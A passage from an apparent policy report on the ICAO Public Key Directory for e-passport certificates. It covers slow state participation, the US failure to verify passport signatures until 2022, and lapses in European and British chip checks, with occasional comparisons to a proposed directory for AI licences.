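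The board's members in 2026 include China, the United States and much smaller issuers such as Bermuda. In February 2022 the ICAO list contained certificates from Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. States on bad terms can share this data because using it commits them to very little. An American officer can use Iran's certificate to confirm that Iran issued a passport without having to admit its holder. A directory for AI licences could work the same way, distributing a regulator's certificate without requiring other countries to accept that regulator's licences. Governments would have to decide separately which foreign licences their cloud operators should honour.

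A contractor does the technical work. The Bundesdruckerei Group, a technology company owned by the German government, won the contract in 2015 and ran the directory for ten years with its subsidiary Veridos. In April 2026, Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) announced that the group had handed the work over to a company called Netrust. ICAO had signed the new contract in March 2025, tested the replacement system that November and launched it on 27 March 2026. All existing participants had moved to it by September.

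The new system has sites in Montreal, Singapore and Amsterdam. The old one was reliable, with no unplanned downtime in 2025, so the replacement mainly addressed other problems. Some participants had struggled with the old connections, and the new interfaces are meant for non-specialists. A dashboard shows participants whether their uploads and downloads are complete and on time. ICAO's staff also get better statistics, which should help them spot a participant that pays its fees but rarely downloads anything. The statistics cannot show whether a border reader used the data afterwards.

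Anyone can download the directory's contents free of charge, including people in states that have not joined. Participants have automatic connections, while others usually have to download and process the files by hand, so free access still takes staff time. Public users must also accept ICAO's terms, which allow only non-commercial use of the master list, forbid republishing it, and do not guarantee that it is accurate or will remain available. Companies need separate permission for commercial use, and 50 had it under a pilot scheme at the end of 2025. A directory for AI licences could not treat companies as an exception, because nearly all the cloud operators checking licences would be companies.

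## Why states were slow to join the directory

Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined the directory on 19 March 2007. Germany and the United States followed in November. Since then, about five or six participants have joined in a typical year. The table compares the number of participants, based on ICAO's list of joining dates, with estimates of how many states issued e-passports at the time.

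| End of | Participants | ICAO member states among them | E-passport issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 2010 | 25 | 23 | over 60 |
| 2014 | 45 | 42 | – |
| 2017 | 60 | 56 | – |
| 2019 | 71 | 67 | over 140 |
| 2021 | 82 | 78 | over 145 (May 2022) |
| 2025 | 107 | 101 | about 160 (July 2025) |
| June 2026 | 110 | at most 104 | – |

Six of the directory's 107 participants at the end of 2025 were not ICAO member states: Hong Kong, Macao, Bermuda, the United Nations, the European Union and the Southern African Development Community. Biometric Update's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options* reported in March 2026 that the directory included 107 of ICAO's 193 members, but the correct number was 101, or 52 per cent.

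A US Central Intelligence Agency paper, quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *International Civil Aviation Organization Public Key Directory*, counted only 15 issuing countries as members in December 2010, well below the number on ICAO's list. The agency may have used an old figure, since the directory had 15 participants between July and October 2009.

ICAO (2025) put the number of states issuing e-passports at 160 for 2025. If every member state in the directory issued e-passports, 59 issuers were still outside it at the end of that year, though the real gap was probably a little larger. In July 2024, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2024* (2025), ICAO wrote to 77 member states to urge those that issued e-passports to join. Only ten more participants joined in the following 17 months.

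These counts give San Marino as much weight as China. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, France and China had all joined by the end of 2008, so the directory probably covered a larger share of the world's travellers than of its states.

### The fee

States often told ICAO that the directory was too expensive, as DerMarkar noted in 2017. At the time, a new participant paid $15,900 to register and an estimated $34,351 a year. By 2026 the annual fee had fallen to $18,421.85.

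For a state that issues 100,000 passports a year, the annual fee came to 34 cents a passport in 2017 and 18 cents in 2026, far less than an e-passport costs to make. A state that issued only 10,000 a year would have paid $3.44 a passport in 2017, enough to matter to a small passport office.

The fee was probably not the main obstacle, since rich countries did not consistently join before small ones. Some small states joined late, such as Saint Kitts and Nevis in 2024, but Seychelles joined in 2014, two years before Finland and five years before Italy. Denmark, Poland and Portugal had still not joined at the end of 2025, though all three could surely afford $20,000 a year.

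The timing of new memberships gives the fee explanation some support. ICAO cut the fee on 1 January 2016. One participant joined in 2015 and nine joined in 2016, some of which may have been waiting for the cut. But the fee fell by another 46 per cent between 2017 and 2026 without much effect on how many joined. There were 27 new participants from 2017 to 2021 and 25 from 2022 to 2025.

Cost sharing also gave states a reason to wait. Under the contract signed in 2016, each participant paid the operator $27,000 a year if 50 were active and $14,200 if 95 were, so the operator received about $1.35 million either way. A state that waited would therefore pay less and find more data in the directory when it joined. But the total fee usually fell by only $1,200 to $2,600 a year, which is hardly enough to make a government postpone a decision.

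Besides paying the fee, a state has to connect its own systems to the directory, write national policies and employ people who understand certificates. Argentina, supported by 16 other Latin American and Caribbean states, told the ICAO Assembly in *Propuesta de oportunidades de mejora en la implementación del Directorio de Claves* (2025) that some countries lacked the infrastructure or expertise to build the directory into their national systems. For a small administration, hiring one specialist could easily cost more than the annual fee.

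### Finding the responsible department

DerMarkar's advice to governments that wanted to join began with "Find out who is responsible". The passport office has the certificates that a state needs to upload, and the border agency needs the ones that other states have uploaded. In many countries the two agencies belong to different ministries. If the passport office pays the fee, much of the benefit goes to another ministry. If the border agency pays, it still depends on the passport office for the certificates to upload.

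Governments involve different agencies in the directory. Australia's foreign ministry represents the country, according to ICAO's participant contact list (2025), while the Dutch official who chairs the directory's board works for the justice ministry. Nigeria's immigration service is putting the system into operation.

In 2024 ICAO wrote to 77 states that had not joined the directory and asked them why. Seven replied. Their reasons included cost, a lack of knowledge about the directory, and continuing discussions about which authority should be responsible for it. So few replies are weak evidence, and governments that had not decided which authority was responsible may have been less likely to answer.

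Unlike the fee, the split in responsibility between issuing passports and checking them can explain why rich countries joined late. This explanation is hard to test, however, because the early participants had the same split. Australia and New Zealand dealt with it in time to join on the first day.

### Pairwise exchange and waiting for others

Some states told DerMarkar that exchanging certificates directly with each other worked well enough. That was reasonable until 2020, because the directory offered country signing certificates only in master lists compiled by individual states. A border authority that did not want to rely on another state's list still had to collect the certificates from each country directly. A state that received most of its visitors from a dozen countries could get most of the certificates it needed by contacting those countries.

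ICAO's own master list weakened that argument in March 2020, but it also gave states a new reason not to join, because the list is free to download. At the end of 2025, a border agency could get certificates from 95 issuers without its government paying anything, though its own state's certificates would not be on the list.

The remaining benefit, to a state as an issuer of passports, is small. ICAO correctly argues that an issuer wastes part of its investment in chips if foreign border officers cannot validate them. But where officers rely on the printed page instead, the traveller still gets in, perhaps after a longer queue because an automated gate would not accept the passport. Few citizens would know that their government could have prevented the delay.

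The small number of existing members might also have held states back. De Jonge (2024), in *Updates on the ICAO PKD*, told a conference that growing participation had built a better resource for everyone. By the same logic, the directory was less useful in 2010, when a new participant could find data from at most 25 issuers, although more than 60 states were issuing e-passports.

From 2008 to 2012, 27 participants joined the directory, followed by 25 in the next five years and 30 in the five after that. If small membership had been the main problem, these numbers should have risen much more as the directory filled up. The steady pace suggests that most states joined when their own passport or border projects were ready, without paying much attention to how many others belonged. DerMarkar recorded another objection that fits this pattern, from governments that said they had to introduce e-passports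 before they could think about the directory.

Between 2010 and 2025, the number of states issuing e-passports grew by about 100, while the number of member states in the directory grew by 78, so more issuers were outside the directory in 2025 than in 2010.

Weak incentives probably explain more of the delay than the fee does. A state could obtain much of the data without joining, its citizens could travel even if its certificates were not in the directory, and no single department gained enough to push the decision through. ICAO could have given states a stronger reason to join by making it a legal duty.

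### What the rules require

ICAO's rules on border formalities are in Annex 9 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded the organisation. The annex contains standards, which bind member states unless they give notice that they will not comply, and recommended practices, which are not binding.

For the directory's first 13 years, Annex 9 covered it only in recommended practices. In 2014 ICAO considered rewording one of them to encourage more active participation and use. By 2017 the annex recommended that states issuing e-passports join the directory and upload their data, and that states checking e-passports join and use the data at their borders.

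ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 28 to Annex 9* (2020) introduced the first binding standard, which has applied since 28 February 2021. It requires states that participate in the directory to upload the data needed to authenticate all the e-passports they issue. It does not require states to join, download other states' data or check signatures. A similar rule in an agreement on AI licences would bind only the governments that had already chosen to take part.

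Even participants have only a light duty. Under a note to the standard, a state meets it by providing its country signing certificates when it first uses them. The note only recommends uploading revocation lists, although a border reader needs them to detect a stolen signing key. A participant can avoid even this duty by notifying ICAO of a "difference", a formal statement that its practice departs from the standard. ICAO admitted in the same letter that states had not always sent these notices on time. It also planned to add questions about the new standards to its security audits of member states, which may put more pressure on governments than the legal wording does.

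The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 9 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025), took effect in July 2025. In a paper written that month, ICAO described the same arrangement, in which uploading is compulsory for participants but joining remains a recommendation for states that issue e-passports, check them or use automated border gates. The directory's board discussed new provisions in December 2025, but ICAO (2026) still described participation as voluntary in February 2026.

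The ICAO Assembly, in which all member states have a seat, has also encouraged states to join. In 2016, ICAO invited the Assembly to urge every member to join the directory and actively use it, and ICAO made a similar request in 2022. According to ICAO's summary, the Assembly's 2025 resolution, A42-17, called on states to join, upload their data and use other states' data at their borders. The draft before the Assembly used the verb "urges" for all three. As of 2025, none of these steps had become mandatory for all members.

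### Participants that shared nothing

Many participants took much longer than the 15 months that ICAO allows for depositing a country signing certificate and starting to use the directory.

In early 2022 ICAO's master list contained certificates from 68 of the 82 participants. Five of the other 14 had joined within the previous 15 months, so they still had time to deposit theirs. The remaining nine were late, including Seychelles, which had joined in March 2014, and Georgia, which had joined in May 2016. Some of the nine may not have been issuing e-passports yet, in which case they had no certificate to deposit.

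At the end of 2024, the list lacked certificates from 18 of the 101 participants. Only nine participants had joined in the previous 15 months, so at least nine of the 18 were past the deadline, nearly four years after the binding standard took effect. By the end of 2025, this minimum had fallen to three. ICAO held 24 import ceremonies in 2025, up from 17 in 2024, though some were for participants replacing an older certificate.

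A participant can also deposit its country signing certificate without uploading any data afterwards. ICAO reported that 61 per cent of participants had uploaded data as of December 2020, and 65 per cent in 2021. It counted 80 participants for 2021, so about 28 had uploaded nothing. Since only 14 were missing from the master list a few weeks later, roughly half of those 28 had probably deposited only a certificate.

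Three years later, in December 2024, the directory had 101 participants but still held only 68 revocation lists. If each issuer had one list, about a third of the participants were not using the directory to tell border authorities about stolen keys, or to confirm every 90 days that there were none.

Downloads are harder to count because ICAO's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give the numbers of participants and certificates, but not how many participants collect other states' data. ICAO's *Update on Annex 9 Developments*, a set of training slides, says that authorities in "many States do not use the PKD for border purposes". Argentina also warned in its paper that some countries did not regularly download certificates and revocation lists, but neither source gives a number.

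States that joined the directory early did not necessarily use it. The United States was the seventh participant, but it spent years in the directory without fully verifying e-passport signatures at its own borders.

Nigeria joined the directory in April 2009 as the fourteenth participant, ahead of most of Europe. By early 2022 it had its certificate on the master list and a seat on the directory's board. Yet in September 2024 its interior minister announced that Nigeria had enrolled in the directory, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria boosts trust in its biometric passport with ICAO PKD enrollment*. The head of the immigration service said the infrastructure was in place as implementation began.

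The minister was probably announcing the start of checks at Nigerian borders, since the country had already been sharing its own certificate for at least two years. If so, Nigeria would have been counted as a participant in the directory for 15 years before its officers began to use the data. It would have owed nearly $200,000 in annual fees for 2017 to 2023 alone, based on the rates in ICAO (2025) and earlier annual reports.

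### Coaching

In November 2020 the board approved a programme to help struggling participants. It pairs a state with a volunteer expert from a more experienced one, who coaches it remotely for some months and may then visit for three or four days. The directory's reserve fund pays for the travel. The coach gives advice but does not do the work, and the coaching stops if the state cannot provide the necessary staff.

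The board expected to coach one or two states a year. The first was Mongolia, in December 2021, the month it joined the directory. Barbados, Cameroon and Uganda followed. In 2024 the programme was also trying to engage Nigeria and Sudan. From 2022 to 2025, ICAO reported coaching for the first four states, while 25 new participants joined the directory.

Coaching one state at a time takes a lot of work. ICAO observed in February 2026 that newer participants tended to have little experience of issuing or checking electronic documents. The board started no new partnerships in 2025 while it redesigned the programme. It was considering a basic course on travel documents for states to complete before coaching, followed by training modules suited to each state. It had agreed in principle to hire a consultant to find out what help participants needed.

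## How the United States left signatures unchecked until 2022

The United States joined the directory in November 2007 but did not begin verifying e-passport signatures in full until June 2022. Throughout this period, it also pressed other countries to issue e-passports. Audits, letters and laws document most of these years.

US pressure on other countries to issue biometric passports began with a border security law that Congress passed in 2002. The law applied to countries in the Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. Congress gave each member until 26 October 2005 to certify that it had a programme to issue passports with biometric and authentication features that met ICAO's standards. The Visa Waiver Program had 42 members in October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* (2024).

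The law gave the US government the same deadline to install equipment and software at all ports of entry that could authenticate those passports. That clause is still in force, in a section of the U.S. Code called *Machine-readable, tamper-resistant entry and exit documents*. The clause does not mention digital signatures, so the government could argue that a weaker check was enough.

### The audit of 2010

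GAO found the missing signature check while investigating whether it was dangerous to buy passport chips from foreign suppliers, a question three members of the House of Representatives had asked. Between June 2008 and January 2010, the auditors interviewed officials at the State Department, which issues American passports, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which inspects passports at the border. They also compared the State Department's signing procedures with ICAO and US technical standards. They did not report trying to get a forged chip past a border reader, so the audit shows what the equipment could do but not how much fraud it missed.

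The State Department's signing procedures were sound, but there was a weakness at the border. GAO had already pointed it out in July 2007, and since then DHS had neither installed more readers nor begun checking signatures.

DHS had bought 500 readers. In 2006 it sent 237 of them to 33 airports, 212 for ordinary inspection lanes and 25 for training areas. The other 263 were in storage or used for training and software development. The 33 airports handled about 97 per cent of visa-waiver travellers, but most of their lanes had no reader, and American citizens mostly went through lanes without one.

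There were also no readers in secondary inspection, the separate area where officers look more closely at suspicious travellers and documents. If an officer at the first desk doubted a passport and sent its holder there, nobody could read the chip.

In the lanes that had readers, the workstations ran the shortened check, which a forger can defeat with a home-made certificate. They also compared the chip's personal details with the printed page. The first time a workstation read a passport, it stored a hash of the photograph for comparison on later visits. This could expose a forger who put a new photograph on a copy of a passport that American officers had read before, but it could not help on a first visit.

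### Slow chips, missing money and a database without an owner

DHS had tested software to do the full check. The software stored foreign certificates and used them to verify the ones on the chips. But DHS never decided which of its offices would run the certificate database, so nobody collected the certificates and the software did not go into use.

Officials also told GAO that chips took longer to read than expected, and gave this as a reason for not installing more readers and for treating the signature check as less important. Officers with a long queue would notice a delay at every passport but miss a forgery that only the signature check could reveal.

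Money was also short. After 2006, responsibility for the readers moved from a DHS biometrics programme to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that staffs the border, but CBP set aside no funds for them. In 2008, DHS transferred $11.4 million to CBP to put readers in every ordinary lane and in secondary inspection.

The shortage of readers soon ended. In February 2011 CBP bought 4,400 new ones, almost nine times as many as DHS had bought before, and planned to have 3,838 in inspection lanes by that April. GAO then marked its 2007 recommendation on readers as implemented. Full signature checks began 11 years later, so a lack of readers cannot explain most of the delay. The certificate database still had no owner, and faster chips and more readers would not have removed the need for one.

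The United States had belonged to the directory for two years by the time of the audit, but membership had not solved that problem. The audit mentions the directory only in a footnote, as a possible source of certificates, but one that not every issuer used. In July 2011 CBP officials still said they had found no cost-effective way to obtain other countries' certificates. The directory was too small to supply all the certificates they needed, but several large passport issuers had already joined, so it was a reasonable place to start.

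### From agreement to refusal

GAO recommended that DHS build the systems to verify signatures in full and work with the State Department to obtain the American and foreign certificates. DHS agreed to both recommendations in December 2009, but committed only to draw up a plan and work out the costs for American passports, and to study whether checking foreign ones was feasible. It also complained that the audit gave a "seriously false impression" of its ability to catch people misusing American passports.

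According to GAO, DHS wrote in May 2010 that CBP would develop a system to validate signatures. In July 2011 CBP officials said they believed such a system would help inspections, but they had not been able to spare the resources and would revisit it the following year. They said they could easily have obtained the American certificates from the State Department but hadn't because they had no software to use them.

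In January 2014 CBP told GAO that it would not build the system, so it would not collect the certificates either. GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented.

CBP said it had higher priorities for its limited resources. It also said the extra security might not be worth the investment, because officers already ran biometric and biographic checks on visa holders and visa-waiver travellers.

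### Whether the other checks were enough

CBP was right to ask what the signature check would add to the checks it already had. The answer depends on the traveller.

Checking the signature added very little for American passports. In October 2008 CBP began receiving the State Department's own passport records, and by the end of 2009 it had the complete historical file. An officer could call up the photograph the State Department had issued and compare it with the one in the passport. This is in some ways better than a signature check, because a forger with a stolen signing key could defeat the signature check but could not change the government's records.

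CBP also had a fairly good case for leaving the signatures on visa holders' passports unchecked. Martel (2022) told the House homeland security committee that most foreign travellers need either a visa from an American consulate or, under the Visa Waiver Program, an online authorisation before they fly. A visa application gives the government a photograph to compare with the person who arrives, so a forger could not simply put a new face on a visa holder's passport, though a forged passport might have fooled the consulate too.

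The argument was much weaker for visa-waiver travellers on their first visit. The government now checks arriving passengers by matching their faces against photographs it already holds. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025) says those photographs come from passport, visa and immigration applications and earlier border inspections. A first-time visa-waiver traveller has usually been through none of these. CBP (2023) told an ICAO symposium that a new mobile app was its first means of collecting biometrics from these travellers before they arrived.

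In 2014, an officer could usually compare a first-time visitor's face only with the photograph in the passport, which a forger would have replaced. Fingerprints could reveal someone who was on a watchlist or had visited before under another name, but not someone with a forged passport whom the government had never encountered. Checking the signature would have helped most with visa-waiver travellers, whose governments the United States had required to issue e-passports.

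CBP could also have argued in its defence that a forger could avoid the signature check by imitating an old passport without a chip. The 2002 law let visa-waiver travellers keep using passports issued before the deadline (U.S. Code, 2013), and some ten-year passports from before October 2005 were still valid in January 2014. Forgers lost that option on 1 April 2016, when the United States began requiring an e-passport from every visa-waiver traveller. The check would have been more useful from then on, but CBP did not start it for another six years.

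An unverified chip might even help a forger. In *US Border Patrol Hasn't Validated E-Passport Data For Years* (Newman, 2018), the cryptographer Matthew Green guessed that most officers go by what is on their screens. If so, false data would be more convincing on a chip than on paper. Martijn Grooten, a security researcher, told Newman that altering a chip still took technical skill. A forger would often also need to alter the booklet and talk convincingly to an officer.

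CBP does not seem to have estimated how many forgeries the check would catch, since it told GAO only that the benefit was unclear. Newman reported that analysts put the cost of a fix in the low millions of dollars. Even $5 million would have been less than half of what DHS transferred for readers in 2008. CBP may have had more urgent uses for the money, but it was judging the check's value with little evidence. The law also still required it to have equipment that could authenticate these passports.

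### Asking other countries to check

Less than two years after CBP declined to validate e-passports, Congress required visa-waiver countries to do so. U.S. Congress' *Visa Waiver Program Improvement and Terrorist Travel Prevention Act of 2015* (2015), which the House passed that December, gave each country until 1 October 2016 to certify that it could validate e-passports at every key port of entry. The bill exempted travel within the Schengen Zone, the European area without routine internal border checks. It also directed DHS to help countries outside the program validate e-passports. The requirements for member countries became law later in December as part of the federal budget, according to the law firm BAL's *Electronic passports required for Visa Waiver Program travelers* (2016).

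The requirement was weaker than it looked because the bill did not define "validate" and relied on each government to certify its own compliance. A country that used the same shortened check as the United States might have felt able to certify that it complied.

The same legislation repealed the subsection of the 2002 law that described visa-waiver passports. The US government's duty to authenticate those passports refers to that subsection, so it is now unclear how far the duty still covers them.

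In February 2018, Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill wrote to CBP about the unchecked signatures. They asked the agency to establish the true cost of the technology and to put a plan for proper authentication into effect by 1 January 2019 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features*, 2018).

A Wyden aide told FedScoop that the senators had only recently learned of the problem (*Two senators say CBP can't detect if passport chips are tampered with*), although GAO's audit had been public for eight years. Unchecked signatures do not delay travellers or give them cause to complain, so politicians had little reason to notice.

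CBP answered that it did not verify the country certificate but compared the chip with the printed page and flagged any differences, as Biometric Update reported in *ePassport digital signatures still can't be verified by CBP*. CBP also said it verified that nobody had tampered with the chip, but the shortened check cannot rule out tampering.

### Deployment and 12 arrests

CBP began full verification in June 2022, almost three and a half years after the senators' deadline. By the time it told Wyden about this, it had validated more than 3 million passports from visa-waiver countries, according to his office's *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*. Wyden attributed the change to his own request. The rule that every visa-waiver traveller must carry an e-passport had also strengthened the case for verification since 2014, though it is not clear whether that influenced CBP.

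CBP could now verify passports from every visa-waiver country except Andorra. Those countries include Denmark, Poland and Portugal, which had not joined the directory, so CBP must have obtained their certificates some other way.

CBP said the system had "contributed to the arrest of 12 individuals" with fraudulent documents. In each case the system raised an alert at the first desk, and officers in secondary inspection then found that the document was fraudulent.

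Twelve arrests in 3 million passports is a rate of 4 per million. Because there were so few arrests, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per million, if the arrests were independent of one another.

The arrests show that people were still trying to enter on fraudulent e-passports and that the new system helped officers find some of them, but these 12 people might have been caught without it. An experienced officer might have noticed some of the documents, and some alerts may have come from comparing the chip with the printed page, which CBP was already doing before 2010. To test its 2014 argument, CBP would have to report how many forgeries only the certificate check detected.

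Nobody can calculate from the 12 arrests how many forgers got through before 2022. Forgers may have been more active when nobody checked the certificates, or less skilled with chips. Some who knew about the new system probably switched to other methods, such as disabling the chip or borrowing a genuine passport from someone who looked similar. A low number of arrests could therefore mean that forgery was rare or that the check was deterring it. CBP may also have turned some people away without arresting them, and it gave no figure for genuine travellers whose passports set off an alert.

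The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that face matching had identified 39 impostors at airports between May 2019 and September 2021, or about 1.3 a month (DHS OIG 2022). Only three of their cases went forward for criminal prosecution. The signature check led to the 12 arrests within about nine months, which is a similar or slightly higher rate. This is only a rough comparison, because the pandemic reduced travel during much of the earlier period and because it compares impostors identified with arrests made.

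Face matching and the signature check also catch different people. Face matching can expose a traveller with somebody else's genuine passport. If a forged passport has the traveller's own photograph, the face will match, and only an earlier record or an inspection of the document can reveal the fraud. Good face matching therefore does not make the signature check redundant, although CBP's argument in 2014 implied that other biometric checks might.

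Face matching has found far more impostors at land borders. Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch 'Impostors' at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* cites a CBP official's count of more than 1,000 since 2018, most of them at pedestrian crossings from Mexico. But Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* reported that CBP still had no complete system for photographing people in cars at land crossings. At Nogales, Arizona, auditors observed a case in which someone with fraudulent papers got through the first inspection in a vehicle lane, and officers discovered the fraud only later.

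CBP does not appear to have published further results from the signature check. Its 2023 presentation to the ICAO symposium was almost entirely about face matching and had no figures on signatures.

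## Signature checks at other countries' borders

No organisation appears to have published a worldwide count of borders that check passport signatures in full. Directory membership is a poor substitute because some participants never use the data. Visa-waiver countries certify to the United States that they can validate e-passports, but this certification does not show how often their officers do so.

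Even the number of countries that issue e-passports is uncertain. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024) cited a count of 171 countries issuing passports with chips in July 2023, which is higher than ICAO's figure of 160 for 2025. According to the report, there was no complete overview of how many of them fully followed ICAO's standards.

The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Europe. EU law requires the signature check, and expert teams visit borders to see whether officers follow the rules. In Britain, an official inspector used the records of individual ports to count how often staff had switched off chip reading.

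### The Schengen rule and its exceptions

Members of the Schengen Zone do not routinely check travellers at the borders between them, so a forger who gets past one country's officers can usually travel on to the others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Schengen Borders Code, therefore sets common rules for the outer border.

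Amendments adopted in 2017 extended those rules to the chip. The Code defines the check as using certificates to verify that the data "originate from the issuing authority" and that nobody has changed them. This definition excludes the shortened check, which the 2002 American law arguably allowed.

Officers have to confirm the chip data through the whole certificate chain unless the check is technically impossible or, for a passport from outside the EU, valid certificates are unavailable.

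The first exception clearly covers a chip or reader that doesn't work, but not a long queue, which makes the check inconvenient rather than impossible. The Code separately lets states relax border checks in exceptional and unforeseen circumstances, but airport crowds in August are predictable.

The second exception could excuse a great deal, depending on what "unavailable" means. ICAO's master list is free to download, so a border authority would struggle to argue that the certificates on it were unavailable. But if the word covers any certificate missing from the officer's reader, an authority could avoid checking most foreign passports by never collecting certificates. The narrower meaning, that the authority could not obtain the certificate, makes more sense, because the broader one would place the lightest duty on the authorities that had prepared least.

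Neither exception tells an officer to ignore a check that has been completed and has failed.

### Skipped checks and ignored errors

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) acknowledged that officers sometimes skip the chip check because of heavy traffic or technical faults. They then rely more on inspecting the document by hand, although printed security features are easier to manipulate than signed data. Several recent evaluations of Schengen countries had found this. Evaluators had also found weaknesses in these manual inspections, which the Commission said might be due to shortages of staff, training or equipment.

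According to the European Commission, it is "even more common" for an officer to let a traveller through after the reader shows that validation has failed, because the officer believes this type of document never works on that machine.

An officer who blames the reader for a failed signature check may well be right. According to the Commission, validation can fail because the reader lacks the necessary certificates, because the issuing state made an error when it encoded a genuine chip, or because the chip is counterfeit or forged. If the reader has no certificate for a country, every passport from that country produces an error, so the error doesn't indicate whether a particular passport is genuine. After a few weeks of such errors, most officers would stop paying attention to them.

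Better software could help. ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool system requirements* advises that an application on the inspection system should interpret the results of the checks. The software could, for example, distinguish a missing certificate from a signature that does not match the data. A missing certificate leaves the officer no worse off than with a passport that has no chip, but a mismatched signature is a good reason to send the traveller to secondary inspection.

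Forgers can exploit the habit of ignoring errors if they learn which passports regularly cause them. The Commission found this particularly worrying because detections of fraudulent EU passports with counterfeit chips or tags had risen significantly in 2022. The detections show that some forgers were making chips, but the rise does not show that more forgers were getting through, since officers may have been looking more carefully.

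The Commission's account is probably accurate, though it gives no figures for how often officers skipped the check or ignored an error. The Commission had a reason to stress the existing system's problems, because it was arguing for a new digital one. But it was also admitting that member states broke a rule it was supposed to help enforce, and evaluators had seen some of the lapses themselves.

Border officers seldom see a fraudulent document, which makes it harder to stay alert. European authorities detected 22,395 in 2023, when travellers crossed the external border 593 million times. That is about one for every 26,000 crossings, so an officer who checked 300 travellers a shift would find one roughly every 88 shifts.

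The signature check would not have caught all of these. It can expose counterfeits (58 per cent) and altered documents (12 per cent) if they have a chip. Genuine documents used by someone else (15 per cent) or obtained by fraud (9 per cent) would normally pass. The figures also include visas and residence permits, and they leave out undetected fraud.

Border officers have to deal with queues every day. When the EU began systematic database checks on its own citizens in 2017, processing took an average of 16.2 seconds longer per traveller. For a flight with 300 passengers, that adds 81 minutes of officers' time, or about 13 and a half minutes at each of six open desks. The signature check was not the main cause of that delay, but it also takes up some of the limited time officers have for each traveller.

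The Commission's 2024 proposal would let travellers use an app to send a copy of their chip's data before the journey. The border authority could then verify the signature before they arrived, which would leave less to do at the border. Travellers would still have to bring their passports. A cloud operator could check AI licences early from the start, because customers normally arrange very large training runs well in advance.

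### Evaluations and the Entry/Exit System

Schengen countries inspect one another through teams of national experts, coordinated by the European Commission, that visit each country, list deficiencies and recommend remedies. This is more supervision than ICAO's members face over the directory, but the process is slow. The Commission's *Implementation of the Schengen system* (2025) reported that many deficiencies persisted years after an evaluation, and that seven countries were late with their follow-up reports in 2024.

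The Entry/Exit System, a new European border database, began operating in October 2025 and covered every Schengen border crossing point by 10 April 2026. It registers most non-EU nationals who come for a short stay and stores their fingerprints and facial images. According to the European Commission's *2026 State of Schengen Report* (2026), countries had recorded more than 60 million entries and exits and over 30,000 refusals by 20 April.

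The Commission credited the system with stopping impostors and people with fake documents, but did not say how many of them signature checks had caught. Fingerprints can reveal a returning visitor who has changed names, but not whether the passport was genuine on the first visit. If a traveller registers with a forged passport, the system links their real fingerprints to a false name, and later visits will appear to confirm it. The signature check is therefore most useful when a traveller first registers, much as it was for first-time visa-waiver visitors to the United States.

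The system does not register EU citizens, so a foreigner with a forged EU passport could avoid it. European governments have little excuse for failing to verify EU passports, since they issue them and can obtain the certificates from one another.

The EU is also planning an online travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. It will not replace the check at the border, because authorities cannot verify that a passport is authentic during the application process.

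The 2026 report shows that ordinary border checks can still go badly wrong, though it gives no compliance rate for chip checks. An unannounced evaluation in December 2025 found serious deficiencies in the checks at Lisbon Airport, and Portugal then began to correct them with help from Frontex, the EU's border agency. The report does not specify which checks were deficient, so chip checks may or may not have been among them.

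### How Britain switched off chip reading

Britain was outside the Schengen Zone and made its own rules. From June 2007, its policy required officers to open the chip in every e-passport. *An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) showed that practice had come to fall well short of that policy.

Inspectors working for John Vine, the independent chief inspector of the UK Border Agency, noticed inconsistent checks while inspecting Heathrow in autumn 2011. Vine raised them with the agency's chief executive on 2 November, and within days the home secretary, Theresa May, had asked him to investigate. May later told Parliament that officials had suspended some checks without ministers' approval (May 2012, *Home Secretary's statement on border security*).

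Vine found that ports had been turning off chip reading well before any minister agreed to it. The ten ports that did this most often turned it off 14,812 times between January and June 2011, or about eight times a day at each port on average. They included Heathrow, Gatwick, Manchester and Calais, where British officers check travellers before they cross the Channel.

The agency had not routinely monitored the deactivations, so nobody could say for certain why they had happened. It suggested that officers might have switched off the function by accident, that trainers might have done so during courses, or that technical faults might have been the cause.

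Queues are another possible explanation for the deactivations. In January 2011 the head of the Border Force, the part of the agency that staffed the ports, asked ministers to let officers open the chips in European passports only at random. Two junior ministers replied favourably, and managers prepared to start at Easter, until Theresa May objected in April. Managers evidently thought they could skip the check when traffic was heavy. But Vine did not link the deactivations to this plan, and eight a day at a busy port could be accidental if the function was easy to turn off.

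The figure also does not show how many travellers were affected, because a deactivation might have lasted for one passport or a whole shift. Nor does it measure signature checks directly. Vine described opening the chip as a way to compare its photograph with the printed one. Verifying a signature requires reading the chip, but a reader may read the chip without verifying its signature.

Queues were the stated reason for a later suspension of checks. Under the pilot scheme that May approved on 22 July 2011, officers could stop routinely opening the chips in passports from the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). They could also stop checking children from those countries against the watchlist if they were travelling with family or a school group. Her office said ports should use these measures only when "the queues get beyond a reasonable length".

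Nobody defined a reasonable length, and ports interpreted the term differently. From 29 July to early November, the ports that Vine inspected used the measures 2,081 times. The Border Force had lost about 600 staff that year. At Heathrow, passenger traffic had risen by 9.1 per cent since 2010 while staffing had fallen by 8 per cent.

Managers at Portsmouth went further without seeking approval. In August 2010 the port's car lanes received new scanners that could read chips, but managers used them only for French identity cards and the documents of travellers from outside the European Economic Area. Officers did not read the chips in British passports or most other European ones until 7 November 2011, when senior managers found out. The port kept no record of how many people this affected.

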